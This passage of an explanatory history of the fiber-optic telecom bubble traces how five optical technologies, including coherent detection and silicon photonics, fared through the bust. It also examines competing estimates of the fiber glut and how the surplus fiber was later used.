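Other industry accounts point to better designs. LightCounting (2008), a market-research firm, attributed price pressure largely to the growing share of cheaper 10-gigabit modules. Its founder, Vladimir Kozlov, told Gazettabyte that the decade's significant progress was in making components smaller, cheaper and more reliable. Small single-chip lasers had replaced high-end lasers that needed complex control electronics. More ambitious products did worse. In 2000, the head of one start-up predicted a $1 billion market for tunable lasers, which can change wavelength, but a decade later the market was worth several tens of millions of dollars.

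Lightwave's *OIDA sees optical transceiver technology achieving 10x performance / 3x price gains* (2005) describes a target the industry set in the late 1990s, to build a 10-gigabit transceiver with ten times the performance of existing ones at three times the price. Manufacturers met it after seven years. That works out to cost per bit falling about 16 percent a year through the boom and the bust. Michael Lebby, head of the trade association OIDA, said in 2005 that sales were still below what the industry had expected, mostly because demand for 10-gigabit traffic had not yet appeared.

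## Five optical technologies that passed through the bust

The data rate per wavelength kept rising through the bust, but not as the industry had planned. In 2001 vendors expected to move from 10 to 40 gigabits per second within two or three years by switching light on and off four times as fast. Large carriers did not start buying such systems in quantity until 2005 and 2006, and by 2008 a rival method, coherent detection, was on sale.

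Three other technologies also went through the bust and later became important: tunable lasers with remotely controlled wavelength switches, large integrated indium phosphide chips, and silicon photonics. The five technologies had different backers and succeeded for different reasons.

### Transmission at 40 gigabits per second

In the fall of 1999, Nortel engineers sent 80 gigabits per second on a single wavelength over 480 kilometers, from Geneva to Paris. One of them, Dino DiPerna, recalls in Ciena's *Coherent optical turns 10* (2018) that this brute-force method worked but was "really, really painful." Ciena bought Nortel's optical business in 2010, so this source is the company's account of its own team's history.

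Chromatic dispersion caused much of the difficulty at 40 gigabits per second. A pulse at that rate is a quarter as long as one at 10 gigabits per second, so it contains a wider range of wavelengths and spreads four times as much over the same distance. The pulses are also only a quarter as far apart, so the signal can travel only a sixteenth as far before they blur together.

A second problem was polarization-mode dispersion. Polarization is the direction in which a light wave vibrates. Slight asymmetries in a fiber make light of one polarization travel faster than light of the other, which also blurs the pulses. This delay drifts over time, so engineers could not cancel it with a fixed length of special fiber, the way they canceled chromatic dispersion. According to Laser Focus World's *High-speed fiber transmission reaches 100 Gbit/s on a single channel*, the first 40-gigabit systems tolerated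 only 2.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) of this delay, compared with 12 for 10-gigabit systems.

A carrier moving to 40 gigabits per second would have needed more regenerators, adjustable compensators and, on many routes, better fiber. According to Ciena's history, the total cost per bit would still have been lower than at 10 gigabits, and before 2001 carriers cared only about that. They then ran short of cash, and Kim Roberts, another member of the team, remembers that they stopped caring about savings over the next five years because they could not afford the upfront cost.

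At an industry conference in the summer of 2001, executives pushed back their forecasts for 40-gigabit sales. The chipmaker Vitesse had expected sales to take off late that year but now expected that to happen in late 2003 or 2004, Light Reading's *40 Gbit/s Takes the Slow Lane* reported. Williams Communications, the only carrier on the panels, saw no need for the technology on most of its routes. Many carriers were still buying 2.5-gigabit equipment, which kept getting cheaper. But Nortel's Michel Belanger claimed that carriers would buy a 40-gigabit system at once if anyone had one to sell (Hardy 2001, *A two-year wait for OC-768?*).

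By the middle of 2002, Lucent was selling a system that could carry 64 wavelengths at 40 gigabits per second each, and Deutsche Telekom was testing it, according to Graydon's *The terabit challenge* (2002). Lightwave's *40-Gbits/sec makes sense now*, which argued for Lucent's product, reported that one 40-gigabit transponder (the unit that sends and receives a channel) cost less than four 10-gigabit ones. In March 2002, according to Light Reading's *40 Gbit/s* (2002), a group of vendors announced that several companies could supply the components and that only willing carriers were missing. Yet carriers did not buy in volume. If the vendors' claims were roughly right, lack of demand had become a bigger obstacle than the technology, at least on routes with good fiber.

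Many system vendors canceled their 40-gigabit programs or suspended them indefinitely. Interest returned in late 2003, but by then the product had changed. *40G moves back onto the agenda* (Freeman, 2004) describes a shelf of equipment from the start-up StrataLight that let a carrier replace 10-gigabit cards in an existing system one channel at a time. StrataLight encoded the signal to occupy a narrower range of wavelengths. The signal could then pass through filters designed for 10 gigabits, and it tolerated three to four times as much dispersion as a conventional 40-gigabit signal.

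In January 2005 Deutsche Telekom's fixed-network unit gave Marconi a three-year contract for what Converge Digest (2005) called Europe's first 40-gigabit optical network. New routers with 40-gigabit ports were a major reason for the purchase. Most other carriers had less reason to buy, because their 10-gigabit systems still had many unused wavelengths. The new channels also cost more than the industry's target of 2.5 times the price of a 10-gigabit channel, according to Lightwave's *DT deal doesn’t mean 40G’s case is closed* (2005).

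AT&T was the largest early customer. It had worked on the technology since about 2000 and run field trials for years before it began installing 40-gigabit channels in volume in the second half of 2006. By October 2008, the channels covered its entire American ultra-long-haul network, more than 80,000 wavelength-miles, according to Lightwave's *AT&T completes 40G IP/MPLS transition* (2008). AT&T's internet traffic was then growing by about 60 percent a year.

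Sales of 40-gigabit components were still small after years of promotion by vendors. An analyst in Hanna's *No relief in sight for optical components sector* (2008) put the 2006 market at $20 million, about 0.4 percent of the market for all optical components. Even in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, another analyst thought the price per bit was only starting to fall below that of 10-gigabit equipment, according to Network Computing's *40 Gbps Optical Shipments Stall*. Lucent's 2002 prices may have been competitive when it set them, but 10-gigabit equipment had since become much cheaper.

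### Tunable lasers and remote wavelength switches

An ordinary telecom laser emits one fixed wavelength, so a system with 80 wavelengths needs 80 kinds of laser, and a carrier needs spares for all of them. A tunable laser can replace any of them. Light Reading's *Sticking to a low-cost model* notes that tunable lasers first caught on as a way to simplify inventory.

Fujitsu was shipping lasers that could switch among four neighboring wavelengths in May 2000, and announced a 22-channel version in 2002, according to Lightwave's *Tunables tune up*. It was harder to build a laser that covered an amplifier's whole band. A laser's wavelength depends on the mirrors or gratings at its ends and the distance between them, and many start-ups adjusted these with tiny moving parts. CoreTek and Bandwidth9 used a movable mirror on top of the chip, and Iolon used small actuators to adjust a cavity outside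 the chip. Agility instead put the whole laser on one piece of indium phosphide and tuned it electrically.

Investors and companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such designs, but most were too expensive or did not perform well enough, according to SPIE's *High performance laser arrays for tunable and parallel link applications*. Nortel paid $1.3 billion for CoreTek and had closed it by January 2003. Bandwidth9 laid off more than half its workers and later suspended operations, citing "limited revenue potential for tunable transmitters in the foreseeable future," as Converge Digest reported.

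Agility was better able to wait because it still had $80 million in the bank during the slump, when few start-ups had enough to last another year, according to Light Reading's *Tough Times for Tunable Lasers*. It used the time to get its lasers designed into system vendors' future products. Four other suppliers agreed on common specifications, which removed the obstacle of relying on a single supplier. In Lightwave's *Widely tunable technologies are still on the optical roadmap*, an Iolon executive explained that a carrier like AT&T would never adopt a new component that only one firm could supply.

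Orders arrived in 2004, when Agility's chief executive told Light Reading that the company was struggling to keep up because vendors now routinely designed tunable lasers into their WDM systems (*Agility Is Alright, Too*, 2004). JDS Uniphase later bought Agility. In 2006 the market was only several tens of thousands of lasers a year.

Tunable lasers are more useful in a network that can redirect wavelengths. Suppose a fiber carrying 80 wavelengths passes a town that needs two of them. The carrier can install fixed filters for those two, but it must send a technician whenever the town's needs change. A reconfigurable optical add-drop multiplexer (ROADM) lets the carrier choose the wavelengths remotely, while the others continue without an expensive conversion to electrical signals and back.

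The earliest ROADMs used a wavelength blocker, which stopped selected wavelengths from continuing along the fiber and sent them to a filter. Later designs used wavelength-selective switches, which can direct each wavelength to any of several outgoing fibers, so they work where many routes meet. Lightwave's *Multidegree ROADMs take center stage* (2006) describes a 2004 trade show as the technology's public debut. In 2006, Verizon and AT&T were eager to get the newer, switch-based kind.

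Verizon's FiOS, which brought fiber to American homes, was the largest early market for ROADMs. The company's network designer told Cablefax (*Optical Outlook the ROADM to Bandwidth*) that FiOS required several 10-gigabit links to many local telephone offices, and that ROADMs were the cheaper way to provide them. Gazettabyte's *ROADMs* cites estimates that ROADM sales grew 46 percent a year between 2005 and 2009, while the market for optical network equipment had grown 8 percent a year since 2002.

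Corning missed this market. Before it left photonics in 2003, it stopped commercial development of its wavelength switches and wavelength blockers and closed the plant, eliminating nearly 200 jobs, according to Laser Focus World's *Fiberoptics industry report*. ROADMs came to depend on these two kinds of component. Corning's versions may have been poor, or the company may have given up a good product a year or two too early.

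### Coherent detection: the first attempt

An ordinary detector measures only the power of the light that reaches it. Light is a wave, so it also has a phase, which is how far along its cycle the wave is at a given moment. If the incoming wave has height A, frequency f₁ and phase φ, the detector's output is proportional to A² and doesn't depend on φ.

A coherent receiver adds light from its own laser, called the local oscillator. If this second wave has height B and frequency f₂, the detector's output becomes proportional to

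A² + B² + 2AB cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t + φ).

The last term still contains the phase. It is also proportional to B, so a strong local laser makes a weak signal much easier to detect.

That sensitivity was the main attraction in the 1980s because it promised longer distances between regenerators. According to a biographical note in *Low-Loss All-Fiber Mode Permuter Design Exploiting Propagation Constant Engineering* (2025), Joseph Kahn achieved the first successful phase-locked detection using semiconductor lasers in 1989, while at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In 1992 he demonstrated a version that carried two bits in each symbol, the basic unit of a transmitted signal.

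But the receivers were very hard to control. The light oscillates almost 200 trillion times a second and every laser drifts slightly, so the receiver had to adjust its local laser continuously to stay in step with a laser hundreds of kilometers away. Two light waves also mix properly only if they have the same polarization, which changes unpredictably as light travels through fiber, so a second control system had to track it.

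The erbium amplifier then made the effort unnecessary by extending the range of links with simple receivers. Xu (2017), in *Digital Signal Processing for Optical Communications and Networks I*, writes that development of coherent systems stopped for more than ten years and revived around 2005.

### How digital processing replaced optical control

The revived version let the local laser drift and corrected the error afterward by calculation. A digital coherent receiver works roughly as follows:

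1. It splits the incoming light into its two polarizations and mixes each with the local laser twice, the second time with the laser's light delayed by a quarter of a cycle. One mixing cannot distinguish a phase of +45° from −45°, but two can. The four resulting signals describe the light's height and phase in both polarizations.
2. Four analog-to-digital converters turn these signals into streams of numbers, billions of times a second.
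3. A digital filter removes chromatic dispersion. The fiber shifts the phase of each frequency in the signal by a predictable amount, so the filter applies the opposite shift. In Xu's notation, it multiplies each frequency by exp(−jDλ²ω²L/4πc), where D is the fiber's dispersion, L its length, λ the wavelength, c the speed of light, j the square root of −1, and ω the frequency's distance from the center of the signal. The square of ω is the reason that a signal four times as fast suffers 16 times as much.
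4. A second filter separates the polarizations, which have become mixed on the way. It doesn't need to know in advance how the fiber mixed them. If the transmitter varies only the phase, every symbol should arrive with the same height, so the filter keeps adjusting itself until the heights are equal. This also corrects polarization-mode dispersion.
5. The processor estimates how far the two lasers have drifted apart. If the data use four phases, 45°, 135°, −45° and −135°, raising each symbol to the fourth power multiplies its phase by four. All four then land on 180°, so the data disappear and any remaining difference comes from the drift. The processor averages this over a block of symbols, divides by four and subtracts the result.
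6. It reads the bits and corrects the remaining errors.

A symbol with four possible phases carries two bits, and sending a separate signal on each polarization doubles that to four. A 40-gigabit channel therefore needs only 10 billion symbols a second, the same as an old 10-gigabit channel, and a 100-gigabit channel needs 25 billion. Using phase and polarization raised the data rate without the very short pulses that had caused so much trouble.

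Digital filtering also replaced the coiled compensating fiber that older systems needed, about one kilometer for every six kilometers of route. Nortel's receiver could correct 32,000 picoseconds of dispersion per nanometer of wavelength. That is enough for 2,000 kilometers of fiber, using Xu's figure of 16 picoseconds per nanometer for each kilometer.

### Nortel's coherent system

In 2001 Nortel's team debated its 40-gigabit program for several months and concluded that its existing approach was unrealistic because customers would not install new fiber. According to Ciena's history, the team brought in engineers from the company's microwave radio group, which was already familiar with digital signal processing. In 2005 it introduced a 10-gigabit transmitter chip that corrected chromatic dispersion digitally. The chip was useful even with an ordinary receiver, so the team could sell it before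 it was able to build a coherent system.

The main uncertainty was the analog-to-digital converters. The receiver needed four fast ones next to its processor, but fast converters were separate devices that were expensive and used a lot of power. Peter Schvan's group designed a converter small enough that four could fit on a chip about 15 millimeters square, made in CMOS, the standard manufacturing process for computer chips. The group's test chip worked in 2006. Nortel launched its 40-gigabit coherent system on March 12, 2008, with two customers. In December 2009 Verizon used the technology to send live traffic at 100 gigabits per second over 893 kilometers between Paris and Frankfurt.

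Verizon's new signal used the same 50-gigahertz slot as a 10-gigabit signal and shared the fiber with live 10-gigabit traffic. It could tolerate twice as much polarization-mode dispersion as a 10-gigabit system, so the carrier no longer had to test its fibers first. But the hardware cost about ten times as much as a 10-gigabit system's, according to Laser Focus World, so the cost per bit was no lower. The new system saved money only where a carrier would otherwise have needed to install more fiber. Coherent detection would therefore have had little appeal in 2002, even if the chips had existed.

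Ciena credits the bust with forcing the team to abandon brute force. That is plausible, but the claim comes from the people whose gamble succeeded, and advances in electronics explain the timing at least as well. Nagarajan, in *Integrated Photonics*, attributes the revival to fast silicon chips and better processing algorithms, which removed the need for very stable lasers and optical tracking. The dispersion problem also predated the bust, so other engineers would probably have reached the same solution once the chips were good enough. The bust may have made Nortel start earlier, but Nortel could not have built the receiver much before 2006.

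Nortel paid more than 100 people to work on the project during the company's worst years, then sold the business two years after the launch. The technology it sold is now standard. At the 2025 European optical communications conference, suppliers were discussing 800-gigabit coherent modules that plug into data center equipment, and processors made with 2-nanometer CMOS, according to Gazettabyte's *ECOC 2025 industry reflections* (2025).

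### Photonic integration in indium phosphide

During the boom, companies promised that indium phosphide would do for optics what silicon had done for electronics. *Indium phosphide technology will propel photonic integrated circuits into a new age* (Chin, 2000) made this case for the start-up Nanovation. Indium phosphide suited this role because a single chip can contain lasers, modulators, detectors and the channels that guide light between them. But according to Nagarajan, the most complex laboratory chips at the end of the 1990s had fewer than 20 components, and those in working networks had about four.

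Component makers shelved much of their work on combining optical parts on one chip when they ran short of cash, and low factory costs in East Asia gave them another reason to keep parts separate. In 2003 ThreeFive Photonics reported a chip with 40 detectors and nine wavelength filters for monitoring a WDM signal, and MetroPhotonics reported a 44-channel monitor. Both companies dropped these products. ThreeFive later became part of Apogee Photonics, which used its skills to make lasers combined with modulators, a much simpler product that sold in large numbers.

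CyOptics had made elaborate chips too, including one that combined a tunable laser, a modulator and a power detector. In *Optical integration moves back onto the agenda* (Rubenstein, 2006), an executive recalled that customers would not pay more than a 10 percent premium over a fixed-wavelength laser.

Infinera succeeded with a more ambitious chip than any of these. In 2004 (Infinera says 2005), it introduced a transmitter chip with more than 50 components and ten channels of 10 gigabits per second each. It was the first chip of that scale to carry live traffic. By 2006, Infinera had a laboratory chip with more than 240 components and 40 channels of 40 gigabits per second each.

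Infinera differed mainly in that it sold whole transmission systems. A component maker had to persuade a system vendor to redesign its equipment around a new chip, and vendors had good reasons to refuse. Alcatel told Rubenstein that its customers wanted to add capacity one channel at a time, and that one failed laser on a multichannel chip could force a carrier to replace the whole card. Nortel and Alcatel had also sold their component divisions, which made it harder for them to design chips and systems together.

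Infinera could design both. It used error correction and electronic dispersion compensation to reduce the performance it needed from its optics, and its engineers designed only what the factory could make reliably. It sold capacity in blocks of 100 gigabits, and argued that a block was cheap enough to buy even if the customer did not yet need all ten channels. One carrier suggested that the system cost 30 percent less than competitors' equipment. Infinera would not give a figure, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

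Infinera depended on investors willing to fund both a chip factory and a systems business before either had revenue. They took a larger risk than the investors in ThreeFive, but their investment succeeded where the earlier one had failed.

### Silicon photonics

Silicon photonics uses the equipment and methods of the computer chip industry to make optical parts on silicon wafers. Research on it began in the 1980s. Silicon is poorly suited to the purpose because it hardly emits light and lacks the electrical effect that engineers normally use to modulate light in indium phosphide.

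In 2004 Intel demonstrated the first silicon modulator to work at more than a gigabit per second. It split a beam of light between two channels. A structure like a capacitor moved electric charge into one channel, which changed the speed of the light there. When the two halves of the beam met again, they reinforced or canceled each other, depending on the charge. Charge has only a small effect on the speed of light in silicon, but a capacitor can move a lot of charge efficiently. Nobody found as good a way to make a laser from silicon, so manufacturers mostly attached lasers made of indium phosphide.

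Intel could fund this work from processor sales, and it was interested in links for computers as well as telecom. Start-ups such as Luxtera brought silicon optical links to market in the late 2000s. By the early 2010s, researchers had also built coherent receivers in silicon.

Silicon photonics could use factories and processes the chip industry had already developed, so it benefited from large investments that had nothing to do with carriers. But those investments did not make silicon better at handling light. In Gazettabyte's *How to shepherd a company’s technologies for growth*, an industry executive describes the choice above 50 gigabits per channel as one between indium phosphide, which performs better, and silicon, which is easier to integrate. Speakers at the 2025 conference reported that silicon modulators were struggling at the highest symbol rates and named indium phosphide and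 thin-film lithium niobate among the alternatives.

### What the survivors had in common

| Technology | State in 2001 | Main sources of money during the bust | First commercial use | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-gigabit transmission | Demonstrations and scarce components | System vendors, start-ups, AT&T | Systems on sale in 2002, large networks from 2005–2006 | Better signal encoding, faster routers |
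| Tunable lasers and ROADMs | Four-channel lasers on sale | Start-up investors, large suppliers | Widely tunable lasers in volume in 2004, ROADMs from about 2004 | Common specifications, savings on spares and labor, FiOS |
| Coherent detection | Largely abandoned | Nortel | 2008 | Fast CMOS converters and processors |
| Indium phosphide integration | About four components per chip in the field | Infinera's investors | 2004–2005 | Joint design of chips and systems |
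| Silicon photonics | Slow laboratory devices | Intel, start-up investors | Late 2000s | Existing chip factories |

Savings on existing networks help explain the first three. StrataLight's cards reused old 10-gigabit systems, tunable lasers reduced the number of spares, and coherent receivers reused old fiber. But Verizon bought many of its ROADMs for a large new network, and Infinera's customers had to buy a new system. Lower costs were also not enough on their own. In 2002, Lucent's supporters were already promising cheaper bits and fewer boxes, but carriers did not want cheaper capacity when they already had too much.

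Coherent detection and silicon photonics depended on progress in other industries. The wireless industry had worked out many of the methods for processing phase that coherent detection uses, and computer chip sales paid for the factories that silicon photonics uses. Optical firms got these advances at little cost, and the advances continued through the bust. ROADMs benefited less, since only some of them used liquid crystals or micromechanical mirrors, which also had uses outside telecom.

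Borrowed technology often failed, though. CoreTek and Bandwidth9 used micromechanical parts in their lasers. MIT Technology Review's *The Microphotonics Revolution* (July 2000) described an optical switch that used inkjet printer technology to create bubbles, which deflected light from one channel to another. The switch was one of the most admired inventions of the boom, but Alferness does not include bubbles in a later list of optical switch technologies. The inkjet industry had learned to make bubbles cheaply, but a telecom switch has to hold a light path steady for years.

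Patient funding is the hardest explanation to test, because it is easy to call a funder patient after a project succeeds. Nortel supported its coherent team but closed CoreTek. Corning could afford to keep making fiber and display glass, yet gave up its wavelength switches. Cash is a better measure because it does not depend on the outcome. Agility's $80 million probably helped it survive until 2004. But another company that had raised nearly $100 million still laid off most of its remaining workers and planned to close its assembly plant.

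The type of company may have mattered more than its patience. Nortel and Infinera both sold complete systems. Hanna reports that one analyst at the 2008 optical fiber conference put gross margins at about 60 percent for system vendors and about 30 percent for component makers. A system vendor could keep more of the gain from a better component and had more money to develop it. Component makers started investing in start-ups again in 2007 and 2008, when JDS Uniphase backed Mintera's 40-gigabit products and Finisar backed Nistica's ROADM components. But by then both products already had customers.

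The five cases are also not independent. Agility's laser was an integrated indium phosphide chip. Coherent receivers need a local laser, preferably a tunable one, and manufacturers have made the receivers' optical parts in both indium phosphide and silicon. Advances in CMOS also helped several of these technologies at once. Because of these overlaps, the five successes are weaker evidence for any common cause than they appear.

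### The missing failures

Once we know which technologies became important, we can easily find a reason for each success. Testing those reasons fairly means looking at the failures too, but they left far fewer records. Ciena had a reason to publish a long history of its coherent team, including interviews, while much of the surviving record of Bandwidth9 is a few lines in the trade press. Nagarajan, who helped develop Infinera's chips, covers the canceled chips from ThreeFive and MetroPhotonics in three sentences and does not explain why the companies dropped them.

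Many cases are probably missing. In the summer of 2001 a venture capitalist told Light Reading that 75 to 80 percent of the start-ups would disappear within 15 to 18 months. That was a guess made in a bad year, and some of these companies were duplicates whose loss did little harm to the technology. Others may have had an idea that nobody has tried since. Any comparison of surviving technologies would miss such an idea, so the bust could have done more damage than these five histories suggest.

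Some abandoned ideas do come back. Wavelength switches succeeded without Corning, and coherent detection succeeded even though it would have looked like a failure in 1998. Hecht points out in *Recycled Fiber Optics* that engineers had also once dismissed single-mode fiber and WDM as impractical. But research on all of these ideas had been published, so later engineers could find it. A start-up's process for making a particular laser was more likely to stay secret and disappear with the company.

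A better test would start with a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as the 970 exhibitors at the 2001 OFC conference. For each exhibitor, a researcher could record who its customers were, how much cash it had, which outside technologies it used and whether anyone was still developing its main product in 2010. Even that list would omit projects inside large companies that were never exhibited, and the coherent receiver began as one of these.

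## What became of the unused fiber

When a carrier went bankrupt, its fiber stayed in the ground, whereas a start-up's process for making a laser could be lost when the company failed. By 2002 American carriers had far more fiber than their traffic needed. People disagreed about how much more, partly because they used "fiber glut" to mean several different things.

### Four kinds of surplus

Fiber is a small part of the cost of a route, and most of the money goes to rights of way and digging. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) explains that carriers therefore laid cables with as many as 432 strands and left empty ducts beside them for later cables. To light a fiber, a carrier installed amplifiers and a WDM system with slots for 8 to 40 channels, then bought the cards for the channels as it needed them.

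| Surplus | What a carrier still had to add before it could carry data |
|---|---|
| Empty ducts | Cable, amplifiers and equipment at the ends |
| Dark fiber | Amplifiers and equipment at the ends |
| Unused wavelengths on lit fiber | A card at each end for every new channel |
| Unsold equipment | A route to install it on |

Manufacturers built from the unsold equipment for 18 to 24 months, until it ran out. The ducts, fiber and empty slots lasted much longer.

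Working channels also have spare capacity, much of it deliberate. Carriers need room for peaks in traffic, and they keep some fibers in reserve in case a cable breaks. Standard data rates also rise by factors of four, so a carrier that outgrows one rate has to buy four times the capacity.

### The 2.7 percent figure

The best-known measure of the glut comes from Dreazen, who wrote in September 2002 that only 2.7 percent of installed fiber in the United States was "actually being used." The article attributes the figure to the research firm TeleGeography but does not define "used."

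TeleGeography's 2.7 percent figure was probably the lit share of potential capacity, meaning what the fiber could carry with every strand lit and every channel filled. Reading it to mean that 97.3 percent of the fiber was dark contradicts the firm's other estimates. A few months later, TeleGeography told Laser Focus World that about 10 percent of fibers carried traffic and that 10 percent of the channels on those fibers were lit, which works out to 1 percent of potential capacity. The 2.7 percent figure is close to that and to the firm's estimates of the lit share of potential capacity for routes into Chicago (1.3 percent) and for Europe (1.8 percent).

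People also confused it with a figure of 3 percent published by the investment bank Merrill Lynch in March 2001. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) describes how the bank's researchers estimated the number of active lines, the kind of traffic on each, how long connections lasted and how much bandwidth they used. They then divided average traffic by the capacity of equipment already in service, so the figure excluded dark fiber. The average had been about 15 percent in the late 1980s, when nobody complained of a glut. A network at 3 percent was about a fifth as busy as that, which is a large surplus but much smaller than "97 percent unused" suggests.

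| Estimate | Made by | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Merrill Lynch | Share of American carriers' fiber that was lit |
| 22% | TeleChoice, 2001 | Share of fiber that was lit on 22 major American routes |
| 10% | TeleGeography, early 2003 | Share of fiber that carried traffic |
| 3% | Merrill Lynch, 2001 | Average traffic as a share of equipped capacity |
| 2.7% | TeleGeography, 2002 | Probably lit capacity as a share of potential capacity |
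| 1% | TeleGeography, early 2003 | Lit capacity as a share of potential capacity |

The meaning of the 2.7 percent figure has continued to change. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?* applies it to fiber laid "in the preceding few years" rather than to all installed fiber.

### The people who denied there was a glut

TeleChoice, a consulting firm, argued in 2001 that the glut was a myth. On 14 of the 22 routes it studied between large American cities, traffic used at least 70 percent of lit capacity, the level at which carriers normally add equipment. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* notes that Williams Communications, a carrier with capacity to sell, had paid for part of the study.

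The finding could still be correct. According to Channel Futures (2001), the average route in the study had 690 fibers, of which about 150 were lit. A carrier whose lit fibers are nearly full needs more equipment, but it doesn't need more fiber if most of what it has is dark. TeleChoice went further and warned of a "near-term dearth of fiber", which was much harder to defend.

OFS Fitel, a fiber manufacturer, predicted a shortage as early as the winter of 2002. Hardy (2002) gives the calculation in *Is too much fiber not enough?*. Merrill Lynch's newer estimate, which treated backup capacity differently, put average use at 10.7 percent of capacity. OFS Fitel assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average, so peaks would need 107 percent. Merrill Lynch thought the ratio was closer to five or six, which would put peak use at 54 to 64 percent. The president of the Telecommunications Industry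 Association, which represents equipment suppliers, warned that some people would pick up the phone and get no dial tone.

By November the association had scaled back its claim. Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (2002) reports the association's conclusion that most routes between the largest cities had enough capacity for another year or two, and that the shortages were inside those cities and between smaller ones. Prices on long-distance routes kept falling for at least two more years, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage.

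### How long a surplus should last

Let S be potential capacity divided by the capacity in use. If traffic grows by a fraction g each year and the capacity of each fiber by a fraction c, the surplus lasts

t = ln S / ln((1 + g)/(1 + c)) years.

Bell Labs reported 60 percent annual traffic growth in *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks*. At that rate, a tenfold surplus of capacity lasts about five years. If 2.7 percent of capacity is in use, the surplus is 37-fold and lasts about eight years. But each fiber's capacity was also growing by roughly 26 percent a year after the bust, which nearly doubles both estimates.

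| Traffic growth per year | Growth in capacity per fiber | Tenfold surplus lasts | 37-fold surplus lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 4.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 60% | 26% | 9.6 years | 15.1 years |
| 48% | None | 5.9 years | 9.2 years |
| 48% | 26% | 14.3 years | 22.4 years |

Better components therefore prolonged the glut, because a carrier that could put ten times as much data on a fiber already in use had no reason to light an unused one.

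Better components had also created most of the glut. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimated that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fiber in the United States grew fivefold and WDM raised the capacity of each fiber a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. If each fiber's capacity had stayed at its 1997 level, the growth in fiber would have roughly matched the growth in demand.

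The lower growth rate in the table comes from the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies, whose estimates appear in *Internet traffic*. American backbone traffic was an estimated 80,000 to 140,000 terabytes a month in 2002 and 3.4 to 4.1 million in 2011. Based on the midpoints of those ranges, it grew 34-fold in nine years, or 48 percent a year. In the same series, traffic grew 59 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, in line with the Bell Labs figure, but that period includes two years in which traffic doubled.

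If each fiber's capacity had stayed at its 2002 level, 34-fold growth in internet traffic would have nearly used up the 37-fold surplus by 2011. But with capacity per fiber growing 26 percent a year, it would have increased eightfold over that period, and the share in use would have risen only from 2.7 percent to about 12 percent. The true share was probably lower, because voice calls on the same fibers grew more slowly than internet traffic.

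Individual routes differed widely from national averages like these. In early 2003, according to Laser Focus World, cables across the Atlantic could carry 4.6 times their lit capacity, while cables within Asia could carry 28 times theirs. At 60 percent annual growth and without better equipment, the Atlantic surplus would have lasted about three years and the Asian one about seven.

### Prices and bankruptcy sales

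Leasing a 155-megabit-per-second circuit between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000. By early 2002 it cost less than $150,000, according to *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002). TeleGeography thought then that the worst of the glut's effect on prices was over, because prices were already at or below carriers' costs.

Prices roughly halved again in the year to mid-2004, falling 55 percent between American cities and 49 percent between European ones (Wired, 2004). TeleGeography analyst Stephan Beckert said carriers kept "finding ways of redefining cost." One way was bankruptcy, because a carrier that had shed its debts could charge less than one still paying interest. Each reorganization therefore put pressure on the survivors. Competition also lowered prices. Capacity between Paris and Frankfurt, which many networks served, cost about a tenth as much as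 capacity between Frankfurt and Belgrade.

Networks themselves sold for very little. Odlyzko's *Internet evolution and misleading networking myths* reports that the carrier 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that sold for $18 million in 2003. That was about 2 percent of the construction cost, and only a tenth of the cable's capacity was lit. The cable cost $10 million a year to operate, so running it for two years would cost more than buying it. A buyer could therefore lose money even at that price if it had too few customers.

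### Who used it, and when building resumed

Companies with cash bought networks from companies that lacked it. Level 3 raised $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett and began buying weaker rivals. Google, which was not a carrier, started buying abandoned fiber in the early 2000s for "pennies on the dollar," according to *Google Throws Open Doors to Its Top-Secret Data Center* (Levy, 2012).

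Unnamed industry sources told Light Reading that by 2005 Google was also seeking bids for a WDM equipment contract worth around $100 million (*Google's Own Private Internet* (2005)). They thought Google wanted to avoid paying other networks to carry its traffic. A Google executive later said the fiber linked the company's data centers to each other and to AT&T's network (Data Center Knowledge's *Google* (2006)).

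Universities leased or bought dark fiber too. *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a government survey in which the share of academic institutions with a dark fiber link to their internet provider rose from 29 percent in 2005 to 47 percent in 2011. The survey does not show how much of that fiber dated from the boom.

Much of the boom's fiber may never have carried traffic. In a 2023 exchange on a network operators' mailing list, Odlyzko, who was asking for real data, gave his impression that carriers had left a lot of it dark because better fiber came on the market. They had often laid four ducts and filled only one, and he had heard that some later pulled the new fiber through the empty ducts. Magorian (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, replied that most of the old long-distance fiber was of the standard type and should still work with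 WDM. The later success of coherent receivers on old fiber supports this view, though carriers may still have left usable fiber dark.

Hardy recalls that until around 2007 financiers would have laughed at anyone who proposed a new network. By then traffic had grown about ninefold since 2002, enough to use up a small surplus but not a 37-fold one. By 2011 companies were installing 19 million miles of fiber a year in the United States, the most since 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Industry Fiber Optic Building Spree*. That amount is almost a fifth of the fiber the country had at the end of 2001.

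Companies laid new fiber while old fiber sat unused because the old fiber was in the wrong places. A Level 3 executive told Communications of the ACM that the company was building to reach new places and new buildings. For example, unused fiber between Denver and Los Angeles doesn't help an office in either city that has no fiber connection.

### Streaming and cloud computing

A popular defense of the boom is that its losses paid for the internet services that came later. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* makes this argument using the economist Carlota Perez's theory that speculative manias produce infrastructure that comes into wide use later. On this view, the surplus fiber was an overhang, meaning leftover capacity that later users could start using faster or more cheaply than they could build their own.

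Some evidence supports the claim. International capacity needs grew more than 22-fold in seven years, according to Cablefax's *TeleGeography long haul bandwidth demand grows*, and carriers met them largely by lighting more wavelengths, which required no digging. *Keep Streaming Videos, the Tubes Are Fine* (Singel, 2008) reported that international internet traffic had grown 53 percent in a year while capacity grew 62 percent, and that peak traffic used only 43 percent of capacity. Online video was spreading quickly at the time, and the long-distance network did not slow its growth.

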